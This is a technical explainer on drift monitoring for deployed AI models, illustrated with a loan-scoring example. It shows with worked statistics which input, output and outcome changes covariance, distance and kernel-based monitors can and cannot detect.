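# Detecting changes in input-output relationships when monitoring deployed AI systems

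## Deployed outputs, drift monitors and the relationships they can watch

A deployed AI system leaves a record of its inputs, its outputs and, sometimes much later, the true outcomes. Drift monitoring compares the recent part of that record with an earlier part that the operator takes as normal, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. Developers build and test a model on past data, but its users, the conditions it makes predictions about and the software around it keep changing after release. The US standards institute NIST describes post-deployment monitoring as crucial for widespread, confident adoption of AI. The meaning of an alarm, or of its absence, depends on which parts of the record the monitor compares.

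Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications. The input, X, is the information in each application, such as the applicant's income, debts and length of employment. The output, Ŷ, is the model's estimate of the probability that the applicant will default within a year. The outcome, Y, is whether the borrower repaid, which the lender learns twelve months later. In consumer credit, this delay is 12 to 36 months, according to Solozobov (2026), *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. The hat on Ŷ distinguishes the model's answer from the truth, because much of the literature uses "output" for both, including Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation for a monitoring software library.

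Two relationships connect these quantities. The input-outcome relationship, P(Y|X), is the distribution of the true outcome given the input, such as the share of applicants with a given income and debts who default. It is a property of the world. The input-output relationship, P(Ŷ|X), is the distribution of the system's answer given the input, and it is determined by the model and the software around it. The developers hope that the scores match the true default rates at release, but the two can diverge afterwards.

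### Three events in one loan book

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X).

The first factor describes who applies, and the second describes what happens to them. Either can change without the other, and a change in the model's behaviour affects neither. Suppose that in the reference year 80% of applicants have low debts, 20% have high debts, and the scores are exactly right for both groups. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the lender grants every loan and uses the score only to set the interest rate.

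| | Share with high debts | True default rate, low / high debts | Score, low / high debts | Mean score | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference year | 20% | 2% / 12% | 2% / 12% | 4% | 4% |
| Inputs change | 40% | 2% / 12% | 2% / 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Input-outcome relationship changes | 20% | 2% / 22% | 2% / 12% | 4% | 6% |
| Input-output relationship changes | 20% | 2% / 12% | 2% / 2% | 2% | 4% |

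In the second row, a comparison website has begun to send the lender more indebted applicants. This is covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable), in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Defaults and the mean score both rise by half, and the model still scores each applicant correctly. If the new applicants had been unlike anyone in the training data, the model might have scored them inaccurately even though P(Y|X) had not changed.

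The third row is concept drift, a change in P(Y|X), whether or not the inputs change too. Suppose interest rates have gone up and heavily indebted households now default at 22%. The overall default rate is 6%, the same as under covariate shift, so the lender cannot tell from that figure alone which of the two has happened. The scores have not changed, and they still rank applicants correctly because those with high debts are still the riskier ones. But the lender charges these households for a 12% risk when the actual risk is 22%. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) singles out this danger in credit scoring, where the probability scale can drift while the ranking still looks intact.

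Concept drift and a change in inputs alone call for different repairs. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, recommends retraining after concept drift, and reweighting or recalibration when only the inputs have changed, where retraining would use scarce outcome data on a mechanism that had not changed. Terms vary, but many authors call a change in P(Y|X) "real drift" and a change in P(X) "virtual drift". "Label shift" or "prior drift" means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) does not. Seldon gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which the illness produces the same symptoms as before but a cough is now more likely to mean pneumonia. Since P(Y|X) has changed, this is concept drift by the definition above, and the inputs have changed too.

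In real lending data, several factors usually change at once. In *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) followed US car loans through the pandemic, grouping borrowers by their credit scores four quarters earlier. Among subprime borrowers, those with scores below 620, the delinquency rate (the share of loan balances at least 30 days overdue) rose from 12% at the end of 2019 to 15% in the third quarter of 2023. Driscoll and colleagues attribute much of this rise to borrowers moving out of the subprime band. The share of consumers in that band fell from about 23% to 18% as many borrowers' scores rose, largely because of relief policies, and the group that remained was riskier. With everyone's score held at its late-2019 value, the 2023 subprime delinquency rate would have been about 10%. P(Y|X) can therefore change without any borrower becoming less reliable,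 because X omits much of what determines repayment and the mix of people with the same X can change.

The last row of the table shows a fault in the lender's own software. A new release drops the debt field before it reaches the model, and every applicant gets a score of 2%. Only P(Ŷ|X) has changed; the applicants and default rates are the same as before. This kind of change has many more possible sources in large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists the model itself, the retrieval system that fetches documents for it, the tools it can call, the user feedback loop and the policy that governs refusals. A new system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before each user's message, can also change the distribution of answers to the same question without any retraining.

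### What the outputs of an unchanged model can reveal

Now suppose that nobody touches the model or the software around it. The output is then a fixed function of the input, Ŷ = f(X), and for any range of scores A,

P(Ŷ ∈ A) = P(f(X) ∈ A).

The right-hand side depends on P(X) and f, but not on P(Y|X). If the economy changes but the distribution of applications does not, next month's scores will have the same distribution as last month's. So will any quantity computed from the applications and scores together, such as an average, a correlation, a distance or the model's stated confidence, because passing the applications through f adds no information. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) gives a theorem to this effect for models that rank shares, showing that when only P(Y|X) changes, no summary of a fixed error estimate g(x) detects the change better than chance. The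 same limit applies if the model samples its answers at random, as chatbots usually do, provided that the sampling rule stays the same and the sampling has no connection with Y except through X.

In practice, the weak point of this argument is its assumption that P(X) stays fixed. A recession that raises defaults will usually also change who applies and what they enter on the form, which moves the scores. But the scores move only as much as the applications do, and that need not be proportional to the rise in defaults. This is why *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats inputs as sufficient for detecting covariate shift but requires labelled data, meaning inputs with their true outcomes, to identify a change in P(Y|X).

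The lender can detect a change in P(Ŷ|X) from its own log, which holds both X and Ŷ on the day of the decision, as long as the log keeps them paired. For example, if half the applicants are salaried and score 3%, and the other half are self-employed and score 5%, a faulty release might swap the two codes. The applications would look the same as before, and the scores would still divide evenly between 3% and 5%, so the swap would show only when each score was matched with its own application. The pairs reveal that the model's behaviour has changed, but the lender still needs Y to tell whether it has become worse, since the change may be a deliberate improvement.

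### One monitoring cycle

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) divides drift detection into four stages, which the lender could run on the loan model every week. First, the lender selects two sets of data: a reference sample, such as last year's applications and scores, and a current window, such as this week's. The reference may stay fixed, grow, or slide forward with time, though a sliding reference can miss a slow change because it shifts along with it. Second, the lender summarizes each set, for example as a histogram of incomes or a table of covariances. Third, the lender computes a statistic, a single number that is larger the more the two summaries differ. Two samples from the same source will still differ by chance, so the fourth stage rescales the statistic to account for that.

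The scale usually comes from a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, for instance that this week's applications come from the same distribution as last year's. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. One way to estimate it is to pool the two samples, then repeatedly split the records at random into two sets of the original sizes and recompute the statistic. The share of splits that match or exceed the observed value is the estimated p-value. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is below a threshold the lender chose beforehand, commonly 0.05. Some monitors skip the test and compare the raw statistic with a conventional cut-off, which is simpler but leaves the frequency of false alarms unknown.

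Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, set up a small version of the cycle. The reference was a fixed sample from a public dataset on incomes. Each day for 30 days, five detectors each checked a new batch of 50 to 500 records against the reference and either raised an alarm or did not. In one arm, the batches came from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. In the other, Singh gradually shifted the ages in the records by 5 to 20 years.

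Three quantities describe how well such a monitor works. The false-alarm rate is how often an alarm sounds when nothing has changed; Singh counts alarm days out of 30 in the arm without drift. Power is how often a real change sets off the alarm, measured there as the share of drift days with one. Detection delay is the time from the change to the first alarm. In symbols close to those of Xie, a monitor with statistic W and threshold b sounds at the time

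τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t > b},

that is, at the first moment the statistic exceeds the threshold. If the change happened at time κ, an alarm before κ is false and the delay of a later one is τ − κ. Raising b buys fewer false alarms at the price of lower power and longer delays. The unit of time needs care too. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily for a month, yields 1.5 false alarms on average, and if the days were independent the chance of at least one would be about 79%.

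A monitor's power also depends on the size and kind of change, so a single figure for power means little unless those are stated. Hinder and colleagues explain that 100 records are enough to identify drift in some data streams, while 10,000 are too few in others. More data help only against changes that make the null hypothesis false. If the null hypothesis is that P(X) has stayed the same, and only P(Y|X) has changed, the null hypothesis is true and the absence of an alarm is the correct result. It is a mistake to read that result as evidence that the model is still right.

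### The main families of monitor

Monitors differ mainly in which data their statistic uses and which null hypothesis they test. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) says a detector can watch inputs, outputs, residuals (the gaps between predicted and observed values) or input-output relationships. In practice, monitors mostly watch inputs and outputs. The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) found only two sources that monitored concept drift.

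A covariance-based monitor uses only means, variances and covariances. It can check, for example, whether average income has changed or whether income and debt still rise together as they used to. Many of these monitors use principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the records vary most. The monitor in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reconstructs each record from five such directions and sets its alarm threshold three standard deviations above the mean reconstruction error.

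Distance-based monitors measure how far apart two distributions are, either column by column or jointly. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) uses several column-by-column measures on lending data, including the Population Stability Index (PSI), which sorts a variable into bins and compares the share of records in each bin between the two distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares complete records using a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two records. A marginal test covers one variable at a time, or the inputs alone, while a joint test treats inputs together with outputs or outcomes as one vector. A joint test could therefore detect the swapped employment codes, which a marginal test would miss.

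Once outcomes arrive, an error-based monitor can track how often or how badly the model was wrong. According to *TRACE* (2026), the Drift Detection Method follows a classifier's running error rate and signals drift when the rate passes a statistically derived threshold. Errors are close to what the lender cares about, but Oda points out that they can also rise because unfamiliar applicants have arrived. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) object in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that much of the research assumes outcomes are available immediately.

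A functional test has the null hypothesis that the relationship is unchanged, even if the inputs have changed. Ordinary two-sample tests cannot check this directly, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) observes. Because hardly any two applicants are identical, the test has to compare outcomes for similar inputs. When it uses the outcome Y, it tests for a change in the world. Replacing Y with the model's output Ŷ makes it a test for a change in the model, which requires no outcome data.

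Probe-based monitoring avoids the problem of changing inputs by keeping them fixed. Every night the lender sends the same fifty invented applications to the live system and compares the scores with those from earlier nights. Any difference beyond the system's ordinary randomness must come from the model or the software around it. Because invented applicants never repay or default, the method gives no information about P(Y|X).

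## Changes that covariance and distance statistics miss

A monitor can miss a real change for three reasons. Its data may not include the variable that changed, as when the lender compares applications but the change is in defaults. The data may include every variable needed, but the monitor may use a statistic that has the same value before and after the change. Or the statistic may change, but by less than it varies by chance in a sample of that size. Collecting more records helps only in the third case, because in the first two the change doesn't affect the statistic, however large the sample.

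Let z be one complete record, a vector of p numbers containing the inputs and the outcome Y. The same arithmetic describes a change in the input-output relationship if we replace Y with the model's output Ŷ.

### Means, covariances and principal components

The covariance of two columns is the average product of their deviations from their means. A covariance matrix Σ lists this number for every pair of columns, with the variances on its diagonal. The most direct covariance-based monitor estimates Σ from the reference sample (R) and the current window (C), then sums the squared differences between corresponding entries, written ‖Σ_C − Σ_R‖².

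Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a single record is, given the reference mean μ_R and covariance matrix:

D²(z) = (z − μ_R)ᵀ Σ_R⁻¹ (z − μ_R).

It counts distance in standard deviations and allows for correlation. If income and debt usually rise together, an applicant with a high income and no debt scores higher than one who is equally far from the mean on both but follows the pattern. Hotelling's T² applies the same idea to the difference between two sample means:

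T² = [n_R n_C / (n_R + n_C)] (z̄_C − z̄_R)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z̄_C − z̄_R),

where n_R and n_C are the sample sizes and S is the covariance matrix that the two samples give when pooled.

A principal-component monitor rebuilds each record from the first k of the directions v₁, v₂, …, ordered from most to least variance in the reference sample. The reconstruction error is the squared length of what is left over. If the means have not moved, the average error in the current window is

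v_{k+1}ᵀ Σ_C v_{k+1} + … + v_pᵀ Σ_C v_p,

which is the window's variance along the directions that the monitor dropped. These are usually the useful ones for detecting change, according to Bette, Schreckenberg and Guhr (2023), in *Sensitivity of Principal Components to System Changes in the Presence of Non-Stationarity*.

Suppose X is standard normal and Y = 0.8X + ε, where ε is independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.36. The relationship then changes to Y = −0.8X + ε. The variance of Y is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1 in both cases, so X and Y are each standard normal before and after the change, and no test of either variable alone can detect it. But the mean squared error of a model that still predicts 0.8X rises from 0.36 to 1.6² + 0.36 = 2.92.

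The joint covariance matrix shows this slope flip, since the covariance of X and Y changes from 0.8 to −0.8. In the reference sample, the direction (X + Y)/√2 has variance 1.8 and the direction (X − Y)/√2 has variance 0.2. A monitor that keeps only the first direction has an average squared reconstruction error of 0.2. After the flip, the two variances swap and the error rises to 1.8. The average squared Mahalanobis distance, computed with the reference covariance, rises from 2 to 9.1.

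Hotelling's T² tests for a difference in means, and both means are still zero. When the samples are large and of equal size, T² has the same distribution as it would without the flip. If the reference is much larger than the window, S is close to the old covariance matrix, which no longer describes the scatter of the window's mean. A test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate then raises an alarm in about 42% of windows. The extra alarms come from the wrong S, and larger windows do not make them more frequent.

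NannyML, a monitoring software company, uses a similar reversal to argue for its principal-component monitor. In its example, customers' ages and incomes rise together in week 10 but move in opposite directions in week 16, perhaps because the later customers are older and more of them have retired. Age and income each keep a standard normal distribution. Principal components fitted to week 9 reconstruct week 10's records well and week 16's badly. NannyML also warns that the method needs complete records, and that filling gaps with a column's mean shrinks its variance and destroys its correlations. A rise in missing values could therefore hide a change or be mistaken for one.

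Reconstruction error keeps less information than the covariance matrix. Suppose two standardized inputs have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with the output. The principal directions have variances of 2.34, 0.46 and 0.2, so a monitor that keeps the first two retains 93% of the total variance. The direction it drops is the difference between the two inputs, which does not involve the output, so if both correlations with the output change from 0.6 to −0.6, the average squared error stays at exactly 0.2. NannyML says its method can miss non-linear changes that preserve every mean, standard deviation and correlation, but the method also misses this linear change. Comparing the covariance matrices directly would easily detect it.

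If the operator set only an upper threshold on the reconstruction error, the monitor would also miss changes that lower the error. In the slope example, a correlation that strengthened from 0.8 to 0.99 would lower the error from 0.2 to 0.01.

Other detectors compare the two samples along one principal component at a time and take the sum or the largest of the differences. In *Linear-time Detection of Non-linear Changes in Massively High Dimensional Time Series*, Nguyen and Vreeken (2015) object that this treats the components as statistically independent. The components are uncorrelated in the reference sample by construction, but they may become correlated later while the distribution of each stays the same, and these detectors would miss that change. Their method also compares the joint distributions of selected pairs of components.

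The choice of reference can hide a change from all of these statistics. Suppose Y = 0.8X + ε on weekdays and Y = −0.8X + ε at weekends, with equal numbers of records from each. The covariance of X and Y over the whole reference is zero, and a weekday that wrongly followed the weekend rule would be no further from that reference than a normal weekday. Bette and colleagues simulated systems with several normal states and found that comparing new data with the expected state, instead of the average state, made changes easier to detect along every principal component. The gain was largest for the components that were already the most sensitive.

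### A reversal that leaves every covariance unchanged

Bette and colleagues point out that means and covariances describe a Gaussian system completely. A monitor that compares all the means and covariances will therefore find any change in Gaussian records if it has enough data. Other kinds of data can change while their means and covariances stay the same.

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half, and let Y = X₁X₂. The outcome is +1 when the two signs agree and −1 when they differ. Then the rule becomes Y = −X₁X₂. A model that returns X₁X₂ was always right and is now always wrong. Each rule allows four equally likely records:

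| | Possible records (X₁, X₂, Y) |
|---|---|
| Old rule | (+1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, −1), (−1, −1, +1) |
| New rule | (+1, +1, −1), (+1, −1, +1), (−1, +1, +1), (−1, −1, −1) |

No record appears in both rows, so anyone who knew the old rule could spot the change from a single record. Every column is +1 half the time under both rules. Under the old rule, the covariance of X₁ and Y is the average of X₁ · X₁X₂, which equals the average of X₂, or zero. It is also zero under the new rule, and every other pair has zero covariance under both rules. The covariance matrix is the identity matrix before and after the change.

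The principal-component monitor misses the change whichever directions it keeps. The new records are the old ones multiplied by −1, which reflects them through the mean and leaves the size of their reconstruction errors unchanged. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 3 for every record under either rule. Even a monitor that compares the full joint distribution of every pair of columns misses the change, because any two columns are independent under both rules. The change appears only in the joint distribution of all three columns, where the average of X₁X₂Y goes from 1 to −1.

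An operator who suspected this could add the product X₁X₂ to the record as a fourth column. Its covariance with Y would go from 1 to −1, and an ordinary covariance monitor would catch the change. But 50 inputs form 1,225 pairs, and the next change might involve a product of three inputs or some other function.

NannyML gives a less artificial-looking example, the Datasaurus, a collection of two-column datasets with nearly the same means, standard deviations and correlation but very different shapes. NannyML's detector classified a switch between two of these shapes as normal variation. NannyML suggests univariate methods for such cases. These can work on the Datasaurus because the distributions of the individual columns change, but they can't detect the change in the sign product example, where each column's distribution stays the same.

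### Distances between columns and between records

For a single column, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

KS = max over t of |F_C(t) − F_R(t)|,

where F(t) is the share of records with a value of at most t. In the Population Stability Index, r_i and c_i are the shares of reference and current records that fall in bin i:

PSI = Σ_i (c_i − r_i) ln(c_i / r_i).

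Both are zero, apart from sampling noise, for every column of the slope flip and the sign product. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) describe such tests as "strictly blind to changes in correlation structure". If the monitor still checks columns one at a time, adding Y as a column helps only when the change also alters the overall distribution of Y, as many real changes do.

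Three common distances can compare complete records. In the formulas, z and z′ are independent records from the reference distribution P, and w and w′ are independent records from the current distribution Q.

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least average distance over which one would have to move the records of P to turn them into those of Q:

W_p(P, Q) = [min E‖z − w‖^p]^{1/p},

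where the minimum is over all ways of pairing the two distributions. The energy distance compares typical distances between the samples with typical distances within them:

energy(P, Q) = 2E‖z − w‖ − E‖z − z′‖ − E‖w − w′‖.

Maximum mean discrepancy does the same with similarities, using a kernel k:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(z, z′) + E k(w, w′) − 2E k(z, w).

If the two distributions are the same, records are as similar across the samples as within them, and MMD² is zero. The monitor estimates MMD² by replacing each expectation with an average over pairs of records. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) shows that the energy distance is a special case, which corresponds exactly to MMD² with a suitable kernel.

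The choice of kernel determines what MMD can see. Take the quadratic kernel k(z, w) = (1 + zᵀw)². Expanding the square gives 1 + 2zᵀw + (zᵀw)², and after averaging,

MMD² = 2‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + ‖M_P − M_Q‖²,

where M is the matrix of average products of the columns, E[zzᵀ]. These averages hold exactly the same information as the means and covariances. MMD with this kernel is therefore a covariance-based monitor under another name. It equals 5.12 for the slope flip and exactly zero for the sign product.

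A characteristic kernel is one for which MMD is zero only when P and Q are the same distribution. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, prove that this holds for the Gaussian kernel,

k(z, w) = exp(−‖z − w‖² / 2σ²),

among others. The bandwidth σ sets how close two records must be to count as similar. With a characteristic kernel on the complete record, a fixed number of columns and enough data, MMD will separate any two distributions. The energy test has the same guarantee if the columns have finite means.

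| Monitor | Slope flip | Sign product |
|---|---|---|
| Any test of the inputs alone | Misses it | Misses it |
| KS, PSI or Wasserstein distance on each column | Misses it | Misses it |
| Hotelling's T² on the joint record, equal samples | Misses it | Misses it |
| Joint covariance matrix | Detects it (0.8 → −0.8) | Misses it |
| Average squared Mahalanobis distance | Detects it (2 → 9.1) | Misses it (3 → 3) |
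| Reconstruction error, one direction dropped | Detects it (0.2 → 1.8) | Misses it (1 → 1) |
| Joint MMD², quadratic kernel | Detects it (5.12) | Misses it (0) |
| Joint MMD², Gaussian kernel, σ² = 1 | Detects it (0.12) | Detects it (0.32) |
| Joint energy distance | Detects it (0.17) | Detects it (0.49) |
| Joint Wasserstein distance, p = 2 | Detects it (1.26) | Detects it (2) |

The values are for the underlying distributions, without sampling noise, and their scales differ from row to row. Joint distances can in principle detect a changed relationship. The claim that "distribution monitoring" cannot detect concept drift is true of tests on the inputs alone, and of column-by-column tests when the marginals stay the same, but it is false of a joint test that includes the outcome. The practical difficulty with a joint test is the number of records it needs.

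Some monitors are designed to ignore certain changes. Viehmann (2021) reports in *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances* that ordinary two-sample tests often reject with p-values around 10⁻¹⁰ when a person would see no relevant drift. For example, a camera's images from one night differ from a reference that covers all hours. Viehmann's partial Wasserstein distance compares the window with only the part of the reference that it most resembles. It would still detect the sign product, because none of the new records occurs in the reference.

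### Irrelevant inputs and the kernel bandwidth

Real records contain many inputs unrelated to a given change. If we add d such inputs to the sign-product example, each an independent ±1 that does not affect Y, the reversal is as complete as before, but the joint MMD² with a Gaussian kernel shrinks.

The Gaussian kernel is a product of one factor per column. Two signs s and s′ that agree contribute a factor of 1, and two that disagree are a distance of 2 apart and contribute e^(−2/σ²). Both cases fit in the single expression a + b·s·s′, with

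a = (1 + e^(−2/σ²)) / 2 and b = (1 − e^(−2/σ²)) / 2.

There are d + 3 columns and so 2^(d+3) conceivable records. The old rule gives each of them the probability (1 + x₁x₂y)/2^(d+3), and the new rule gives it (1 − x₁x₂y)/2^(d+3). The difference between the two is 2x₁x₂y/2^(d+3). MMD² is the sum, over all pairs of records, of the kernel times this difference for each record in the pair. It becomes

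MMD² = 4 · E[x₁x₁′ · x₂x₂′ · yy′ · k(z, z′)],

where z and z′ are now independent and uniform over all the conceivable records. Because the columns are independent under that distribution, the expectation splits into one factor per column. For X₁, X₂ and Y, the factor is the average of ss′(a + b·ss′), which is b. For each irrelevant input it is the average of a + b·ss′, which is a. So

MMD² = 4b³a^d.

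At σ² = 1, a is 0.568 and b is 0.432. Going from no irrelevant inputs to ten reduces MMD² from about 0.32 to about 0.001 and the energy distance from 0.49 to 0.006.

These figures exaggerate the loss of power, because the noise in the estimate falls too. When a permutation test shuffles two samples of n records each, the standard deviation of the estimated MMD² is approximately

√(8[(a² + b²)^(d+3) − a^(2(d+3))]) / n.

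The table uses this to estimate how many records each sample needs for the true MMD² to be three standard deviations above zero. The last column uses the median heuristic, a common rule that sets the bandwidth from the median distance between records, which gives σ² = d + 3 here.

| Irrelevant inputs | MMD² at σ² = 1 | Records needed at σ² = 1 | Records needed with the median heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
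| 0 | 0.32 | 8 | 37 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 94 | 1,300 |
| 40 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 90,000 | 26,000 |

With ten irrelevant inputs, MMD² at σ² = 1 is almost 300 times smaller than with none, but the test needs only about 11 times as many records. As irrelevant inputs are added, a monitor that compared the raw MMD² with a fixed cut-off would stop detecting the change long before a calibrated test did. Even so, each additional irrelevant input at this bandwidth raises the number of records the test needs by about a quarter, and with 40 of them it needs more than many lenders handle in a week. Someone who knew which three columns to check could still detect the change by hand from a single record.

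The bandwidth matters because it decides which kinds of difference count. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that MMD² with a kernel of this type is a weighted average of squared differences between the two distributions' characteristic functions, which describe a distribution by its frequencies much as a spectrum describes a sound. A Gaussian kernel gives less weight to higher frequencies, and the wider it is, the more it concentrates on the lowest. For the sign product, the squared difference at frequencies ω₁, ω₂, ω₃ and so on is

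4 sin²ω₁ sin²ω₂ sin²ω₃ cos²ω₄ … cos²ω_(d+3).

All three sines vanish near zero, so a wide kernel averages over the region where the two rules look the same. When σ² is large, b is close to 1/σ². The contribution to MMD² is then proportional to 1/σ² for a difference in one column's mean, 1/σ⁴ for a difference in a covariance, and 1/σ⁶ for the sign product. A very wide Gaussian kernel is still characteristic, but in samples of realistic size it behaves much like the quadratic kernel.

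A very narrow kernel has the opposite fault. It counts records as similar only if they are nearly identical, and hardly any are when there are many inputs. For the sign product with ten irrelevant inputs, the best bandwidth is between these extremes, at a σ² of about 1.7, but an operator would need to know the form of the change to work that out. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that the problem is general by constructing, for any characteristic kernel that meets their conditions, pairs of clearly different distributions with an arbitrarily small MMD.

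For high-dimensional differences in means, *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) proves that the power of Gaussian MMD does not depend on the bandwidth once the bandwidth exceeds the median heuristic's choice. In this range, its power equals that of tests designed for means. For the sign product with ten irrelevant inputs, however, doubling σ² from 13 to 26 raises the number of records needed from about 1,300 to about 5,200.

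Changes in the mean can also become harder to detect as columns are added. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) dispute the belief that kernel and distance tests work well with any number of columns. They attribute this belief partly to confusing estimation with testing. The error in an estimate of MMD² is on the order of 1/√n for any number of columns, but if the true MMD² shrinks as columns are added, the same error makes it harder to distinguish from zero.

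They attribute another part to the choice of examples. Earlier simulations had often shifted the mean of every column by the same amount, so each new column added evidence of the change. Reddi and colleagues kept the total evidence constant by holding the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions fixed. In one experiment, they shifted the mean of a single column by 1 and added columns that did not change. Power fell as the number of columns grew, at every bandwidth they tried. The median heuristic worked best when the data were Gaussian, but wider kernels did better with data from a Laplace distribution.

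A change confined to the input-output relationship is harder to detect because the distribution of each column stays the same. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* that as the number of input variables grows, and the bandwidth grows with the typical distance between records, the joint MMD² approaches a constant times the MMD² of the outcome column alone. Any two records are then about equally far apart relative to the bandwidth, so the input part of the kernel is nearly the same for every pair and carries no information about which outcomes belong with which inputs. If the overall distribution of outcomes has not changed, the limit is zero.

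Jin and colleagues simulated an outcome that was the sum of one or two inputs plus noise. In the second sample, they reversed the sign of that sum for a random share of records. Each sample had 400 records, and the test's nominal false-alarm rate was 5%.

| Number of inputs | Joint MMD power, 40% of signs reversed | Joint MMD power, 80% of signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 28.4% | 100% |
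| 200 | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| 2,000 | 6.6% | 4.2% |

With 200 inputs or more, the test raises an alarm about as often as it would with no change. A test of the relationship itself, run on samples of the same size, detected the 80% reversal in every run with 200 inputs, so the data still contained evidence of the change. A second experiment, also with 200 inputs, used a vector outcome in which each part depended on a different input. As the number of relevant inputs rose from 7 to 14 to 21, the power of joint MMD against an 80% reversal rose from 21% to 41% to 61%. This suggests that the share of columns involved in the change matters more than the total number of columns.

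The proof that MMD and energy tests detect every difference given enough data keeps the number of columns fixed while the number of records grows, so these failures do not contradict it. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) reports a result by Zhu and Shao (2021) for high-dimensional data: permutation tests based on energy distance, or on MMD with a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel, can fail even in the limit if the two distributions differ but have the same marginals. A lender with thousands of records and hundreds of inputs may be closer to this high-dimensional setting than to the one in the proof.

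Wasserstein distance has a different weakness, which is that it is hard to estimate when records have many dimensions. In the sign-product example, the true distance is exactly 2 for any number of irrelevant inputs, because reversing the sign of Y is always the smallest change that turns an old record into a new one. But Viehmann notes that the estimate from n records of dimension d approaches the true distance only at a rate of n^(−1/d), compared with n^(−1/2) for MMD. With ten irrelevant inputs, each rule allows 4,096 different records. Two samples of 500 from the same rule have few records in common, so the estimated distance between them is also large, and the true distance of 2 between the old and new rules is hard to distinguish from sampling error.

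Computing time also limits the sample size. An exact MMD compares every record with every other, so doubling the records quadruples the computation. Pullu and colleagues, who work with a table of 137.5 million rows at the online retailer Trendyol, could apply it to only a few thousand records at a time. For the full table, they replaced the kernel with 200 random wave-like functions of each record, known as random Fourier features, and compared the averages of these functions. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of records, but a finite list of averages can no longer distinguish every pair of distributions. Tan and colleagues instead split the samples into batches, compute a distance within each pair of batches and run a t-test on the results. They report more power than an unbatched test given the same computing time.

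A covariance comparison can therefore be more sensitive than a joint distance with a characteristic kernel. In the simulation by Jin and colleagues with 200 inputs and 80% of signs reversed, the covariance between the outcome and the first input goes from 0.7 to −0.42. With 400 records in each sample, that difference is about nine standard errors, which would be detectable even after correcting for checking all 200 inputs. A covariance comparison can never detect the sign product, but it would have detected this reversal, which joint MMD almost always missed.

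## Why every monitoring score leaves some changes invisible

The covariance matrix misses the sign-product reversal because it reduces each sample to averages that the reversal does not change. Any monitor that replaces a record with something simpler has the same problem. Let z be a complete record and A(z) the score that the monitor computes from it, such as a Mahalanobis distance, a prediction error or a model's stated confidence. Suppose the records are independent and their distribution changes from P to Q. If A(z) has the same distribution under P and Q, the change does not affect the distribution of the stream of scores or of anything the monitor computes from the scores, such as an average, a histogram or the output of a second model. The monitor therefore raises alarms exactly as often as it would have without the change.

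Some changes are invisible whenever different records share a score, because probability can move between those records without changing the distribution of scores. A score that turns fifty inputs and an outcome into one number usually gives many different records the same value.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* uses a classical result, Le Cam's lemma, to show how well a detector can do when the two score distributions differ only partly. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the changed samples that the detector flags and the unchanged samples that it passes. Guessing gives 50%. The best any detector can achieve is

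½ (1 + TV),

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the loan book, the covariate shift raised the share of applicants with high debts from 20% to 40%. For a single application, TV is 0.2, so no rule for detecting the change has a balanced accuracy above 60%. For 100 independent applications, TV is about 0.97 and the limit is about 99%. When only the default rates change, TV between the two sets of applications is zero for any number of them, and the limit stays at 50%.

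This formula uses the distributions of the whole batch. If the share of applicants with high debts stayed at 20%, but these applicants began to arrive in groups, each application would have the same distribution as before. The number of applicants with high debts would vary more from day to day, and a monitor that tracked this daily count could detect the change.

### What remains out of reach without true outcomes

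If the model has not changed, every score that a monitor can compute without outcomes is a function of X. By the principle above, no such score can reveal a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) is stable, as in the loan book. A combination of these scores is also a function of X, so it has the same limit.

Solozobov checked this on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an online lender, with four monitors that tracked the inputs, the scores and the model's confidence. Reversing the recorded outcome of up to 25% of the loans in a year changed none of the readings. Because the monitors never use the outcomes, this mainly checked the software. In a more useful comparison, Solozobov added the same noise to the inputs in two copies of the data and reversed outcomes in only one. The readings were again identical.

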